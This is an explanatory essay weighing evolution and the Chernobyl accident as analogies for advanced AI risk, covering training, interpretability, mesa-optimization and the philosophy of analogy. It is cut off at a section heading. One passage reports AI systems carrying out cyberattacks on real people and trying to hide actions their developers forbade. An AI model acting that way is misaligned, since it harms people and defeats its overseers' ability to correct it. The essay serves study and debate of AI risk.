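# Evolution and Chernobyl as Analogies for Advanced AI Risk

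## The two comparisons and the terms they use

Much of the debate about the dangers of advanced AI relies on comparisons with familiar things, because the AI in question does not exist yet. The worry is about superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task. People expect difficulty with its alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers or users intend. One common comparison is between the training of AI and the evolution of the human species. Another is between AI development and nuclear reactors and other complex technologies that have failed disastrously. The best-known such failure is the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine.

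The evolution comparison starts with natural selection, which long favoured those of our ancestors who left the most descendants. Yet people today do not try to leave as many descendants as they can. They want things that used to go along with having descendants, such as sweet food, sex and status. Once they had the technology, they invented birth control and sucralose, which tastes sweet but contains no energy. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rely heavily on this history in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). They expect that training an AI to be helpful will give it wants that match helpfulness only roughly, and only under the conditions of training. In *A lot of people want kids*, part of the book's online supplement, they predict that such an AI would end up pursuing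 "a pointless shadow" of what any human would wish.

The accident comparison starts from technologies that failed even though engineers understood them far better than anyone understands AI. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Jakub Kraus (2025) recounts how they compare aligning a superintelligence to work on space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security. A probe's defects often show only after launch. A reactor's reaction amplifies itself and can accelerate faster than its operators can respond, and the margin for error may be narrow. Security software has to withstand an opponent who searches for any unusual case its developers overlooked. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would pose all of these difficulties together, and that a failure might leave nobody to try again. They also describe a success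 in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*. The physicist Enrico Fermi ran a reactor under a university stadium in 1942 with hardly any visible safety measures. It did not melt down, because Fermi had worked out beforehand where the danger lay and stopped short of it.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and two co-authors focus on organisations instead in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They point out that Chernobyl exploded during a safety test that an ill-prepared night shift mishandled, and that NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger in the same year despite having some of the best engineers in the world. They argue that neither disaster required a malicious actor or a race against a rival. Reactor engineers also have settled theory and components stress-tested to the extreme. AI developers have no comparable theory and work with less reliable parts, so Hendrycks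 and his co-authors expect accidents in AI too and want organisations to concentrate on keeping them from cascading into catastrophes.

### How a model gets its numbers

A current AI model consists of a huge collection of numbers, called weights, and a fixed sequence of calculations that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as the next word of an answer. The design is loosely based on the brain. Layers of simple processing units pass signals to one another, and each weight sets the strength of one connection. Nobody chooses the values of the weights. They start out random, and 3Blue1Brown's *Neural Networks* explains that a model in that state produces gibberish.

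Training repeats one small step an enormous number of times. The computer feeds the model a piece of text without its last word. The model gives every possible next word a probability, and a score (usually the logarithm of the probability) records how well it did on the word that really came next. Then comes gradient descent, the method that adjusts every weight a little in the direction that improves the score. For a single weight *w* and a score *S*, the adjustment is

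new *w* = old *w* + η × (∂*S*/∂*w*)

The slope, ∂*S*/∂*w*, is how fast the score rises as the weight rises. The learning rate, η, is a small number that the engineers pick. If raising a certain weight by 0.001 would raise the score by 0.002, the slope is 2, and with a learning rate of 0.0001 the weight goes up by 0.0002. If the slope were −2, the weight would go down by the same amount. The computer does this for all the weights at once, then moves on to more text. Engineers usually work with an error to reduce instead of a score to raise, hence the word "descent". CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the cycle as "guessing, checking, and updating".

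This stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). It produces a base model, which can continue almost any kind of text but is not yet an assistant. Developers then train the model further, using examples of good answers and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, and each attempt receives a number, the reward. The training procedure changes the weights to make high-reward attempts more likely and low-reward attempts less likely. Some rewards reflect the preferences of human raters, and others come from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is right.

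The word "reward" can mislead because it suggests a treat that the model receives and enjoys, when it is only a number that determines how the weights change. A model with a long history of high rewards might have learned to pursue the reward, the kind of behaviour that earned it, or something else that happened to accompany both in training. The evolution comparison is about which of these to expect.

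### Why nobody can read a goal off the weights

Although the weights fix everything a trained model does, an engineer cannot open the file and look up what the model is after. This was possible with older software. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov, whose builders could have stated the exact meaning of every number in it and foreseen what changing that number would do. A trained network has no entry for its goal. Whatever makes it act as though it wanted something is spread across billions of weights, and gradient descent set their values only by whether the score improved. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, repeats a colleague's description of such systems as "grown more than they are built".

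Interpretability, the field that tries to work out what the numbers mean, has had real successes. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an impressive one, though it explained only one wrong answer to one question. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, investigated why a small language model kept answering that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. They looked at the model's activations, the temporary numbers it produces while processing a question, and found strong activity in places associated with dates, the attacks of 11 September and Bible verses. As a date or a verse number, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed that activity, the model answered correctly.

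The claim that the weights themselves are unreadable has needed a qualification since November 2026. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a tiny network and asked which computer game the network had learned to play. Without any tools, Astra correctly identified the game as Breakout, with 99 percent confidence. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) then got correct answers for three games from a much smaller model, which took 46 to 65 minutes per game.

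This result does not extend very far if Goedecke (2026), *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, is right. The network's inputs carried labels such as "agent" and "moving objects", its first layer connected directly to the squares of the game board, and three lines of code are enough to draw a picture from which a person could guess most of the games. Kraus speaks of 500 billion weights in a language model, about 29 million times as many as Astra read. The trainers also already knew the name of the game. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about what a system would pursue in conditions unlike its training, and no one has read that from the weights of a large model.

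Two of the teams best placed to reverse-engineer AI models have scaled back their goals. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability group had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems of more immediate use. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms inside networks. One reason for the change is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it out, so developers more urgently need ways to monitor what happens inside them.

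### Natural selection and inclusive genetic fitness

Natural selection occurs when organisms differ in traits that they pass on to their offspring and that affect how many offspring they have. Next Big Idea Club's *The 3.5-Billion Year R&D Lab We Can All Access but Barely Use* describes a patient who died of a bacterial infection after doctors had tried all 26 antibiotics available in the United States. Bacteria that happened to carry protective genes survived and passed those genes on to their descendants, so resistance spread without any bacterium intending it.

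Counting an organism's offspring is a fair first measure of its success, but it leaves a puzzle: many animals help their relatives at a cost to themselves. The biologist W. D. Hamilton solved it in 1964. Relatives share genes by descent, so a gene can also spread by making its bearer help a relative who is likely to carry a copy of it. Inclusive genetic fitness therefore adds two things together. It takes the offspring that an organism has by its own efforts, and to these it adds the extra offspring that its help gives to relatives, weighted by how closely related they are. A gene for helping spreads when

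*rB* > *C*

This is Hamilton's rule. *C* is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, and *B* is the number the relative gains. *r* is their relatedness, roughly the chance that the relative has inherited the same copy of a gene from a common ancestor. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.

Suppose a bird that could raise two chicks raises only one and uses the time saved to bring food to its sister's nest, where three more chicks survive as a result. The cost is 1, the benefit is 3, and *rB* is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5. This is more than the cost, so the gene for helping spreads. The bird's inclusive fitness has risen from 2 to 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. If the nest belonged to a cousin, *rB* would be only 1/8 × 3 = 0.375, and selection would work against the gene.

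The bird doesn't calculate any of this. It may simply feed any chick that begs near the place where it hatched, a habit that helps spread its genes as long as most chicks nearby are kin. Yudkowsky's early essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* draws the general lesson that organisms carry out behaviours that raised fitness in the past, without aiming at fitness. The essay's example is human taste, which led people to scarce sugar and fat fifty thousand years ago and leads them to ice cream today. In the evolution comparison, inclusive genetic fitness corresponds to the score or reward in AI training, and human desires correspond to whatever an AI ends up wanting.

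### Three claims that need separate evidence

Yudkowsky and Soares direct their warning at future systems, and Kraus notes that no existing one worries them in the same way. But AI is getting closer to the systems they warn about. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents, models that plan and use tools to reach a goal, could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. That figure is already out of date. By November, as Takehi and colleagues describe, GPT-6 Astra could find and repair a fault in the weights of a small language model that kept sending it into loops. Astra edited 0.016 percent of the weights, and the model's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent. Goedecke thinks a good human researcher could have done the same, a comparison that itself shows how far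 AI has come. AI systems have also behaved badly. Lindsey mentions cyberattacks by Claude and other AI systems on real people and systems, and attempts to cover up actions that their developers had forbidden.

Because systems like these are in use, it matters what the comparisons are supposed to prove, and people use them to argue for at least three different conclusions.

The evolution comparison is used mainly to argue about what AI systems will want. Even if that argument succeeded completely, it would not establish that a superintelligence would kill everyone. Steven Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* divides the book's thesis into three parts: a superintelligence will have goals we did not intend, thriving humans will be in the way of those goals, and the superintelligence will be able to get rid of us. Human evolution bears mostly on the first part. An AI with unintended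 goals might still be harmless if the goals were modest or if it lacked the power to act on them.

To predict how fast AI abilities will grow, people use a different part of human history. Evolution worked slowly for hundreds of millions of years, then produced a species that learned and accumulated knowledge far faster than genes could change, and AI might take off in the same way. The "sharp left turn" is the feared moment when an AI's abilities suddenly generalize widely while its alignment does not. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* rejects this argument on the ground that the human take-off had causes peculiar to evolution. The self-amplifying reaction in a reactor is a second model for sudden growth. Whether growth is sudden matters because, as Kraus observes, without a sudden jump developers might go on using each generation of AI to help align the next.

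The remaining conclusion, about how AI systems and their makers will fail, rests on the accident comparison. It could be true even if training gave AI exactly the goals its developers intended, because a careless organisation can cause a disaster with a machine that has no goals. Yudkowsky and Soares see the central problem as "the gap between before and after", a phrase from a passage that Adler quotes. Engineers can test their methods only on an AI too weak to kill everyone, and the methods then have to work the first time on one that is strong enough to do so.

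## When an argument from analogy supports its conclusion

The arguments about what AI will want, how fast it will improve and how its makers will fail all take the same form. Someone starts from a familiar case, the source, notices that an unfamiliar case, the target, resembles it, and concludes that the two are alike in some further way. With *S* for the source, *T* for the target and *Q* for the further feature, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the form roughly like this:

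1. *S* resembles *T* in certain known respects.
2. *S* also has the feature *Q*.
3. Therefore *T* has *Q*, or something similar to it.

Many worthless arguments fit this form, and nobody has found a general rule that separates them from the good ones. The number of similarities is an unreliable guide, although John Stuart Mill thought that if two things agree in nine out of ten known properties, they will agree in the next one with a probability of about 0.9. The count depends on how finely one divides up the properties, and many similarities have nothing to do with the conclusion. For example, "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical structure as "has the same length as" among lines. Swans of one colour tend to gather in groups, but no one infers from this shared structure that lines of equal length do too.

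A similarity can even count against the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which makes life on Mars a little more plausible. Mars is colder now than it was 3.5 billion years ago, so it resembles Antarctica more closely, but ancient Mars is the better candidate for life because cold hinders life. The psychologist Dedre Gentner defines analogy by shared relations rather than shared properties (Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*). This definition rules out many superficial comparisons, but it doesn't solve the problem in the Mars example.

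### Hesse's table

In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed a way to lay out arguments from analogy that makes their weak points easier to see. Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, reproduces her simplest example, a table about whether people live on the moon.

| Earth | Moon | Kind of analogy |
|---|---|---|
| spherical | spherical | positive |
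| atmosphere | no atmosphere | negative |
| humans | ? | neutral |

The positive analogy consists of the known similarities, and the negative analogy of the known differences. The neutral analogy consists of the features of the source that may or may not recur in the target, and the argument's conclusion is always one of these. Hesse calls the comparisons across each row horizontal relations. Vertical relations run down a column and connect one feature of the Earth with another, usually as cause and effect. In this example, the vertical relations determine whether the argument works. Being round does nothing to produce people, but people need air, so the Moon's roundness is no reason to think it has people, and its lack of air defeats the argument.

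Hesse set three conditions for a good argument from analogy: the two cases share some observable similarities, those similarities are causally connected in the source to the feature in question, and there is no known essential difference between the cases. The old theory of heat failed the third condition. Physicists had treated heat as a fluid because it flows from hot places to cold ones, but they later learned that heat is not conserved, and conservation was central to the theory of fluids.

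The conditions are probably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, and suggested that lightning too would be attracted by metal points. His argument was a good one even though he knew of no cause that connected the twelve properties with attraction to points, only that they went together.

The evolution comparison fits into the same table. One row of each kind is enough to show the problem.

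| Natural selection and humans | AI training | Kind of analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Genes that raise fitness spread | Weights shift towards a higher score | positive |
| Nobody chose what to select for | Engineers choose the score and can change it | negative |
| People want things other than offspring | ? | neutral |

Adding more rows to the table would not help much. Someone has to work out which features of natural selection led people to want sweetness and sex for their own sake, and whether the difference in the second row involves one of them.

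### Bartha and Norton on what carries the inference

In *Norton's material theory of analogy*, Bartha (2020) starts from the vertical relations, which connect features within the source or within the target, and states two conditions. First, the advocate must spell out how the known similarities are connected to the further feature in the source, whether by a cause, a proof or a strong correlation. Second, there must be no obstacle to the same connection holding in the target. A difference between the source and the target matters only if the connection depends on it.

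One of Bartha's examples comes from geometry. Of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. Does the cube have the largest volume of all boxes with the same surface area? Rectangles and boxes differ in countless ways, so the place to look is the proof. Call the sides of the rectangle *a* and *b*. The perimeter fixes *a* + *b*, and two positive numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal. The area *ab* is therefore largest when *a* = *b*. In a box with sides *a*, *b* and *c*, the surface area fixes the sum

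*ab* + *bc* + *ca*

and the product of these three terms is (*abc*)², the square of the volume. Three positive numbers with a fixed sum also have their largest product when they are equal, and that requires *a* = *b* = *c*. The fact about sums and products that proved the result for rectangles also works for boxes, and the extra dimension turns out not to matter. If the proof had needed something that only flat figures have, the resemblance between squares and cubes would have counted for nothing.

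The philosopher John Norton doubts that anyone can complete a list of such conditions. In *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), he argues that every general scheme allows some bad arguments and that each repair requires another. On his view, only particular facts about the things under discussion justify an inference. For example, chemists measure the melting point of a few samples of bismuth and report it for all bismuth. They can do this because bismuth is an element. Norton points out that an argument of the same form about wax would be fragile, because "wax" is a name for many different mixtures.

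Galileo used such a fact to argue by analogy that the moon has mountains. Through a telescope, he saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, which grew and then merged with the advancing edge of the bright part. On Earth, the rising sun lights up mountain peaks before the plains, so Galileo concluded that the points of light were mountain peaks, and calculated a height of about four miles for the tallest. According to Norton (2011), in *Analogy*, the fact behind this inference is that straight rays of sunlight cast the moon's moving shadows. The Earth is only a convenient example, and Galileo could have used a person's head turning in a lantern-lit room, where the tip of the nose lights up first. The moon also has depressions that look like seas, but that resemblance misled people because the moon has no water to fill them.

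Bartha objects that this fact is often what a scientist hopes to discover, so it can't be the starting point. In 1871 the physicist George Johnstone Stoney suggested that hydrogen gives off light only at certain frequencies because its molecules vibrate somewhat like a violin string. Bartha thinks such an argument can be respectable even though its conclusion is false. In *Author's Responses*, Norton (2020) replies that the frequencies come from quantum jumps, so the inference never had any warrant.

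The dispute matters for AI because nobody knows for certain which facts, if any, connect natural selection with the training of a superintelligence. By Norton's standard, the argument from evolution is already good or bad, but we cannot yet tell which. By Bartha's, its conclusion can deserve serious consideration in the meantime, provided its advocates name the causal link and no known difference between the two processes breaks that link. Norton grants that criteria like Bartha's could be useful in practice. It seems reasonable to use them to decide what to investigate, but to wait for the facts Norton requires before putting much confidence in a forecast.

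### Four uses of a comparison

How much an argument needs also depends on what someone wants from it, and people use evolution and Chernobyl for at least four purposes.

Some comparisons only illustrate a point. Saying that engineers grow an AI more than they build it, for example, helps a newcomer picture how training works. No conclusion depends on this comparison, so it only needs to be clear and not mislead readers about the point under discussion. It becomes a problem when it leads readers to believe something nobody argued for, such as that an AI must have an organism's urge to survive.

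An analogy can also prove that something is possible. Humans, for example, refute the claim that any process that selects hard enough for one result must produce a creature that wants that result. One genuine counterexample is enough, however unusual it is, but it has to fall under the claim. Humans don't refute someone who claims only that gradient descent will instil the intended goals, because gradient descent didn't produce humans. Similarly, Chernobyl proves that a safety test can destroy the plant it was meant to protect, but it doesn't show how often to expect this.

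To show that an outcome is *likely*, an advocate needs much more: a known link between cause and outcome in the source, reason to believe that the target contains the cause, and some idea of how often the outcome follows. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that other planets also orbit the sun and rotate, and that several have moons. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think them inhabited. The philosopher Susan Stebbing found this plausible because Reid claimed so little. Mill rejected the argument because so much that might matter was unknown. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between "plausible" as a degree of probability and "plausible" as meaning only that an idea deserves investigation. Reid's similarities may well make the idea of inhabited planets worth investigating without making it probable.

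Finally, a comparison can suggest what to test. Franklin ended the list of properties with "Let the experiment be made." In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect that only morphine was known to have. Schaumann guessed that it might relieve pain as morphine does. The similarity was a good reason to test the drug, though it would not have justified prescribing it. Tests on animals and then on people confirmed the guess.

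Engineers handle the Reynolds analogy in the same spirit. It holds that a fluid moving through a pipe loses momentum to the wall by the same process by which it loses heat. In numbers,

*f*/8 = *St*

where *f* measures friction and *St*, the Stanton number, measures heat transfer. If the equation holds, engineers can measure the friction, which is easy, and calculate the heat transfer, which is hard to measure. They found out how good the analogy was by checking. It works roughly for gases in turbulent flow, and fails for liquids and for smooth flow. Norton observes that nobody tried to settle the question by weighing similarities against differences.

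Even an analogy used to suggest tests can mislead researchers. Some nineteenth-century physicists were so attached to the comparison between atoms and tuning forks that they spent years looking for musical harmonics in the spectra of the elements. An analogy also can't suggest tests unless it predicts something that observation could contradict, and critics say the AI analogies don't.

### What one case is worth

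When the claim is about likelihood, Bayes' theorem shows how far a single case should move an opinion. Its simplest form uses odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds express what someone believed before considering the case. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true.

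Take the hypothesis that strong selection usually produces minds whose goals depart from whatever it selected for. According to the rival hypothesis, this depends heavily on circumstances. Suppose that someone finds the two equally credible, so that the prior odds are 1 to 1, and then considers humans. Under the first hypothesis, the mismatch between human wants and reproduction had a probability of, say, 0.9. Under the second it had a probability of 0.6. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, the posterior odds are 1.5 to 1, and the probability of the first hypothesis rises from 50 percent to

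1.5 / (1.5 + 1) = 60 percent

The change is modest for such a striking story because the case had a probability of 0.6 even if the hypothesis was false. A case is strong evidence only if it would have been surprising had the hypothesis been false. If that probability were 0.1, the ratio would be 9 and the posterior 90 percent. The starting point matters just as much. With the ratio of 1.5, someone who gave the first hypothesis only a 10 percent chance would end up at about 14 percent.

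Arguments from analogy also face what philosophers call the problem of old evidence. Everyone in the debate knew about contraception long before hearing the argument from evolution. If that knowledge already shaped a person's starting estimate of 50 percent, multiplying by 1.5 counts it twice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one solution, which is to use the analogy to help set the prior odds and not count it again as new evidence. When scientists can still experiment on the source of an analogy, they can avoid the problem by producing new results. Drug tests on animals work this way, and experiments on small AI models could too, if the small models resemble the large ones in relevant respects.

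### Screening off

In the calculation, humans are one case of something more general. Whether that case is relevant to AI depends on why it turned out as it did.

Suppose that a kettle blows a fuse and its owner begins to worry about the toaster. The worry is sensible, since both might be too much for the wiring of the house. Then the owner finds that the kettle has a frayed cord, which caused the short circuit, and that the toaster's cord is sound. The kettle is now irrelevant. The toaster may still blow a fuse for some other reason, but it is no more likely to do so than if the kettle had never failed. If *M* stands for what the owner has learned about the two cords, then

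P(toaster fails | kettle failed, *M*) = P(toaster fails | *M*)

Philosophers say that *M* screens off the kettle's failure from the toaster's. In general, once we know the mechanism behind an outcome in the source, the outcome is no further evidence about a target that lacks that mechanism. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, uses the example of an exploding car to make this objection to one argument about sudden growth in AI abilities.

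Screening off is only as good as the knowledge behind it. Suppose an observer is unsure whether the target has the mechanism and gives this a 30 percent chance. If the outcome has a probability of 0.9 with the mechanism and 0.1 without it, its overall probability is

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34

which is more than three times what it would be if the observer could rule the mechanism out. A critic of the evolution comparison therefore has to do more than find a difference between brains and neural networks. The critic has to show that the difference removes whatever caused the mismatch in humans.

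An analogy is unnecessary if we already know a general law that covers the target. If we knew that every process of a certain kind produces unintended goals, and that AI training is such a process, we could conclude that AI training produces unintended goals without mentioning human evolution. An analogy is therefore most useful when our knowledge is incomplete but we have some idea of what caused the outcome in the source and some reason to suspect the same cause in the target.

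Much then depends on how one describes the mechanism. One description is that selection acted on brains only through the behaviour they produced, and much of AI training might work the same way. Another is that selection could shape what people learn only through their genes, a limit that AI training does not share. Both descriptions are true of humans, and the dispute over the evolution analogy is largely about which one explains why people use birth control.

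### Choosing the class and choosing the case

The choice of description also affects any probability estimated from past frequencies. A fifty-year-old who smokes and runs marathons belongs to the classes of fifty-year-olds, smokers and marathon runners, each with its own death rate. Choosing which rate to apply is known as the reference class problem. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist.

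The advice gives little help with advanced AI, because the answer depends on which class AI is put in. Powerful new technologies have a reassuring record, since none has wiped out humanity, but species that arrived among less capable ones have a much worse record. The class that seems closest, general intelligence that arose through a long process of optimization, has humans as its only clear member, and one case is too few to give a reliable frequency. People who start from different classes can all reason correctly and still reach very different conclusions. They can't calculate which class is right, so they have to argue about causes.

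People also choose their examples with a conclusion in mind. The presentation of an analogical argument "is always partisan", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because advocates stress similarities and critics stress differences. The earlier figures can show how much this matters. Suppose that an advocate looks through five independent cases, each of which fits the hypothesis with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.6 if it is false, and reports one that fits. The chance of finding at least one is

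1 − 0.1⁵ = 0.99999 if the hypothesis is true

1 − 0.4⁵ = 0.98976 if it is false

The likelihood ratio falls from 1.5 to about 1.01, and the posterior from 60 percent to just over 50 percent. The story is just as vivid, but the audience should hardly change its mind, because the advocate could almost certainly have found one that fitted whether or not the conclusion was true. If the advocate had reported all five cases and they had all fitted, the ratio would be 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and the posterior about 88 percent. If only four had fitted, the posterior would be about 56 percent.

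Chernobyl comes to mind as an analogy for AI because it exploded. Most reactors have run without disaster, and few people use them as models for AI. This selection doesn't matter if the analogy is only meant to show that a certain kind of failure can happen, but an estimate of how often complex technologies fail must give each safe reactor as much weight as Chernobyl. Yudkowsky and Soares do discuss a success, Fermi's reactor in Chicago, but adding one hand-picked success doesn't make the examples a representative sample.

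### How comparisons move opinion and policy

A comparison may persuade people even if it meets none of these standards. In the best-known experiment on this, published in 2011, the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short text about crime in a city that called crime either a beast or a virus. Readers of the beast version leaned towards law enforcement, while readers of the virus version gave more weight to measures like those used in public health. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* notes that most readers of the virus version still chose law enforcement, though by a smaller margin.

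Follow-up experiments have produced conflicting results. In 2014, Gerard Steen and colleagues added a version of the text without any metaphor and found no effect of the metaphor. Thibodeau and Boroditsky responded with new experiments in 2015 and found the effect again. A single word can probably shift opinion a little under some conditions. These studies give no reason to think that a metaphor alone would turn an audience for or against AI, but they did not test the effect of hearing the same comparison for years.

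Decision-makers may be more swayed by analogies than the readers of a short text, because they turn to precedents when information is scarce and time is short. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied how American officials decided in 1965 to fight in Vietnam. The officials compared Vietnam with Korea, the appeasement of Hitler at Munich and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu. Khong argues that these precedents influenced the decision and were not just used to sell it to the public. The Korean War mattered most. Officials took it as evidence that American troops could stop a communist advance, and also that striking North Vietnam too hard might bring in China, which helps explain why President Johnson chose gradual escalation over heavier bombing.

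One official, George Ball, objected at the time that South Korea had a stable government and had suffered an open invasion, whereas South Vietnam had a weak government and faced an insurgency. In Hesse's terms, Ball was pointing to a negative analogy that affected the causes of success in Korea, but his argument did not prevail. Khong attributes this to a psychological tendency to pick precedents by their surface resemblance to the present and then keep them despite contrary evidence. Khong's main case is a war that went badly, so the book is better evidence of how precedents can mislead than of how often they do.

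Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI in his survey for the Institute for Law & AI. He sorted them into five groups, by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how we relate to it, what people use it for, or what side effects it has.

| Group | Examples | What they bring to a policymaker's attention |
|---|---|---|
| Essence | brain, alien, black box | human-like traits, deception, lack of accountability |
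| Operation | evolutionary process, complex adaptive system | unexpected solutions, "normal accidents" |
| Relation | tool, animal, legal person | reliability, protection from abuse, liability |
| Function | weapon, strategic asset like nuclear weapons, adviser | proliferation, arms races, privacy |
| Impact | pollutant, source of catastrophic risk | energy use, whether to pause development |

Both comparisons examined here resemble analogies in the second row. An official who thinks of AI as an evolutionary process will worry about systems that score well in perverse ways. One who thinks of it as a complex adaptive system will worry about small faults that combine. Neither will think first of energy use or who profits.

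Maas describes five points at which comparisons influence policy. They affect which inventions attract support. Soviet philosophers in the 1950s rejected the comparison of people with machines, and Soviet science came to treat computers as aids to human thought rather than thinking machines. Comparisons also affect which scholars study a technology. For example, the likeness between software and legal texts attracted lawyers. They help put issues on the agenda, too. Campaigners won bans on blinding lasers and landmines by emphasizing the injuries these weapons cause, though this approach has worked less well against "killer robots". Comparisons also suggest which rules to apply. Officials who regard AI as a product turn to product safety law, which can miss risks that arise during development. Finally, comparisons influence court cases. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called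 the systems collage tools that store compressed copies of their work. Defenders compared the systems to an art inspector who only takes measurements, which would make the training lawful.

Most of this evidence comes from case histories, in which it is hard to tell whether a comparison caused a policy or merely accompanied it. Maas also holds that a metaphor cannot be "wrong", only more or less suitable for a purpose. That is reasonable for a label like "frontier model", but not for a comparison offered as evidence. Someone who argues that AI will acquire unintended goals because humans did is making a prediction that can be false.

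### Tests for the arguments that follow

- Does the argument conclude that something can happen, that it probably will, or only that someone should look into it?
- What caused the outcome in the source, and how well do historians, biologists or engineers understand that cause?
- Does advanced AI have the same cause, or does some known difference remove it?
- How probable was the outcome in the source if the conclusion about AI is false?
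- How did the advocate come to choose this case, and how did comparable cases turn out?
- What could researchers observe in real AI systems that would count against the conclusion?

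## The argument that humans do not want what evolution selected for

The evolution argument about what AI will want has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection optimized humans for inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Humans do not aim at inclusive genetic fitness.
3. The gap between human aims and fitness widened as humans became more intelligent and gained new options.
4. AI training resembles natural selection in whatever respects produced this gap.
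5. Therefore a trained AI will want something other than what its developers trained it to pursue.

Much of the criticism concerns the claim that AI training resembles natural selection. Some critics also reject the claims about humans. If they are right, the argument fails even if AI training does resemble selection.

### How an illustration became a forecast

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, used evolution to explain a technical distinction. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible plans or outputs for those that score well by a standard represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights for those that score well by a standard programmers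 choose. The model it finds may also be an optimizer, with a standard that nobody chose. Hubinger and colleagues call such a model a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* is Greek for "below").

Suppose developers reward a program for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. A program that heads for doors and a program that heads for anything red will earn the same reward. Their difference appears only in a maze where the door is blue and something else is red.

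"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses humans as its example from biology. Most organisms, such as plants, just carry out responses that worked for their ancestors. Humans search through possible plans, and they don't choose among them by how common each would make their genes. They can therefore do things their ancestors never did, such as build computers, and can also decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues did not expect the comparison to survive close scrutiny. They called it "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" and based their case on other arguments.

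In 2022 Yudkowsky used the comparison to support a much bigger claim, in a list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. He wrote that human behaviour stayed in line with reproductive fitness even after farming began, and diverged from it when a great deal of technology, including contraception, arrived too quickly for selection to respond. Kaj Sotala (2023) later singled out this passage for criticism in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*.

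In the same year, Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, called evolution "the central analogy" and gave a reason why the gap should grow with ability. An ape eats because it is hungry, and it can't follow the reasoning needed to eat for the sake of its genes. Humans can follow that reasoning but still don't eat for that reason, and they would resist anyone who tried to replace their pleasure in food with calculations of fitness. Soares argues that skills carry over to new situations because many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think well, while nothing comparable brings a mind's goals closer to those its trainers had in mind.

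In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use food to argue that there is no reliable relation between what a mind's training rewards and what the mind ends up wanting. Selection gave people a taste for sugar, fat and salt, but many prefer ice cream to bear fat with honey and salt, even though ice cream contains less energy. Some deliberately choose sucralose, a sweetener with almost no calories.

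*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, explains how such tastes arise. A squirrel that stored nuts to survive the winter and breed would need to understand winter, hunger and mating. An urge to bury nuts requires a much simpler brain, so mutation could produce it by chance. Human ancestors also had to eat long before they could understand nutrition. Selection could more easily make sugar taste pleasant than build in a concept of health.

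This account also explains how new options can widen the gap without any change in tastes. Suppose honey scores 9 for sweetness and 9 for energy, fruit 6 and 6, and roots 2 and 4. A creature that always picks the sweetest food takes the honey, which also gives it the most energy. If someone then offers it a sweetener that scores 20 for sweetness and 0 for energy, it picks the sweetener and gets no energy.

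### Whether fitness was ever the target

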